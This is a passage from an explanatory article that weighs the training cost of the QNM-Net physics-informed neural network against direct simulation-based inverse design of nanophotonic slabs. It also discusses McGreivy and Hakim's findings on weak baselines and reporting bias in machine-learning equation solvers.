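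They also measured the break-even point for a simple model of fluid seeping through a porous material. With 1,000 training solutions on a 64 by 64 grid, the network had to make about 31,000 predictions before it saved time overall. Training took about 97% of the initial computing time, because the conventional solver needed only 9 milliseconds per solution. When each simulation takes ten minutes or more, as some optical ones do, generating the training data takes most of that time instead. This favours the Chalmers approach, because a surrogate is most useful when the calculation it replaces is slow.

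When a network needs less data, though, the other work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose training a slab network takes an hour, as long as six ten-minute simulations. If the researcher tries 50 versions before choosing one, training takes as long as 300 simulations, nearly twice the time needed to simulate 160 slabs.

For a designer, the practical alternative is to run the search on the simulator itself. Lilja and colleagues estimate that this often takes hundreds to thousands of simulations, one after another. Counting simulations is a reasonable way to compare the two options, and *Gradient-Informed Bayesian and Interior Point Optimization for Efficient Inverse Design in Nanophotonics* (2026) uses the same measure for design methods, because other computing costs are negligible when each simulation takes minutes or hours. Dividing the training simulations by the simulations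 for one direct search gives the number of devices at which the two approaches cost the same:

| Training data | Simulations | Devices, if a direct search takes 500 simulations | Devices, if it takes 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs, QNM-Net | 160 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Slabs, standard network | 1,600 | 3 | 1 |
| 40,000 simulations cut tenfold | 4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 40,000 simulations cut threefold | 13,300 | 27 | 7 |
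| 40,000 simulations | 40,000 | 80 | 20 |

On these figures, QNM-Net for slabs saves computation from the first device, even though a one-off design is usually the worst case for a surrogate. But the table overstates this advantage. The solver handles each of the 200 frequencies separately, so 160 slabs require 32,000 solutions, while a designer who needs only five frequencies can skip the rest. The adjoint method uses two simulations per step, so 300 steps at five frequencies take 3,000 solutions. QNM-Net then breaks even at about 11 devices and the standard network at about 107, so the physics layer still gives a tenfold saving.

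The Chalmers demonstration didn't save any simulations, and wasn't meant to. Designing the five slabs directly would have taken about 3,000 simulations (300 steps per slab, with two simulations per step), while the team's dataset contained 10,000. Someone repeating the work with 160 training slabs would need far fewer simulations.

For a single device, the network can be faster than a direct search even though it uses nearly seven times as much computing. The steps of a direct search have to run in order, so 600 ten-minute simulations take about four days. Training simulations don't depend on each other, so a computer that runs nine at once can finish 4,000 of them in about three days. A designer in a hurry may therefore prefer the network. This advantage disappears with several devices, because the same computer could run nine direct searches at once.

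Khaireh-Walieh, Langevin and colleagues (2023) give similar advice, without the arithmetic, in *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics*. They recommend neural networks for highly repetitive design work, such as choosing the many cells of a metasurface, and for devices that need answers in real time. They prefer conventional optimisation for a single target, and suggest exploring the possibilities systematically when a structure has only three or four design numbers. The Chalmers slab has five, which is close to that limit. Free-form cells suit a network better, but the physics layer saves less with them.

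### How strong the competition was

The tenfold saving also depends on the method used for comparison. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed studies from a neighbouring field, which uses machine learning to solve equations for fluids and related systems. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a conventional method, 60 (79%) used a comparison that was easy to beat.

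They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also gets faster when its user accepts a rougher answer. The second is to compare with an efficient conventional method. When the pair repeated ten of the studies with stronger conventional methods, those methods beat the neural network in seven. One network reported to be 12 times faster was actually 35 to 500 times slower.

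The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but its advantage fell from about a thousandfold to sevenfold. If the sevenfold figure applied to the 30,000 predictions in Huang and colleagues' example, the conventional solver would finish them in under 20 minutes, far less than the 12 hours needed to prepare the network.

The review also found evidence of bias in what researchers publish. In a random sample of articles, 220 of the 232 abstracts that reported experimental results mentioned only positive ones. McGreivy and Hakim concede that this suggests negative results are missing but doesn't prove it. They also excluded metamaterials and inverse problems, so the 79% figure doesn't apply directly to optical design.

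Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. Brandstetter, lead author on one of the ten studies that McGreivy and Hakim repeated, replied in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024) that the field needs stronger benchmark problems. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still treats the finding as valid, and adds that a network specialised for one equation and one geometry shouldn't be compared uncritically with a general-purpose solver.

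The main Chalmers comparison does well on the first rule because it measures how much data different networks need to reach a similar error. The contrast between a millisecond and ten minutes is less fair, because the simulation is more accurate than the network. A coarser simulation with the network's error might take only one minute. γ would then be 10 in Huang and colleagues' formula, and a network trained on 160 ten-minute simulations would need to make at least 1,600 predictions to break even.

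The simulation may not be the most efficient one either. Benzaouia and colleagues calculated a surface's modes instead of simulating every frequency. If that shortcut also worked for the slabs, training data would take less time to produce for every network, and QNM-Net would save less time by needing less of it.

The rival networks in the slab test were fairly weak. They were similar to networks that other groups use, but they had to learn even the slab's symmetry from examples. Lilja and Tassin later cut the training data for slabs about tenfold by using symmetry alone, so a standard network with symmetry built in might come close to QNM-Net. The rival networks in the metasurface test were stronger, since they used the group's proven image network, and the saving was smaller. McGreivy and Hakim likewise found that articles with strong comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. But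 the metasurfaces are also much harder to predict, so the stronger rivals are only one possible reason for the smaller saving.

For the slabs, a method without a neural network could be harder to beat. Khaireh-Walieh and colleagues suggest considering conventional interpolation when a design has few parameters. A researcher could fit the resonance formula to each simulated slab, then fit a polynomial to each of the five physics parameters. A cubic polynomial in five variables has 56 coefficients, so 160 slabs would be more than enough to determine them. It is unclear whether the result would be accurate enough. If it were, the small dataset would be due almost entirely to the formula.

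The most important missing comparison is with the earlier physics-based networks from EPFL, Duke and Xu's group. Lilja and colleagues expect QNM-Net to match those networks but didn't test this. Optics and Photonics News presented the expectation as a fact, though its report was otherwise the most careful and included both the threefold result and the missed resonances. The published results can't show whether the expectation is right, because each group worked on different structures with different amounts of prior knowledge. If it is right, the tenfold saving is largely a benefit of physics layers in general, which other groups had already reported. QNM-Net's own advance would then be its more general formula, with modes that an engineer can check.
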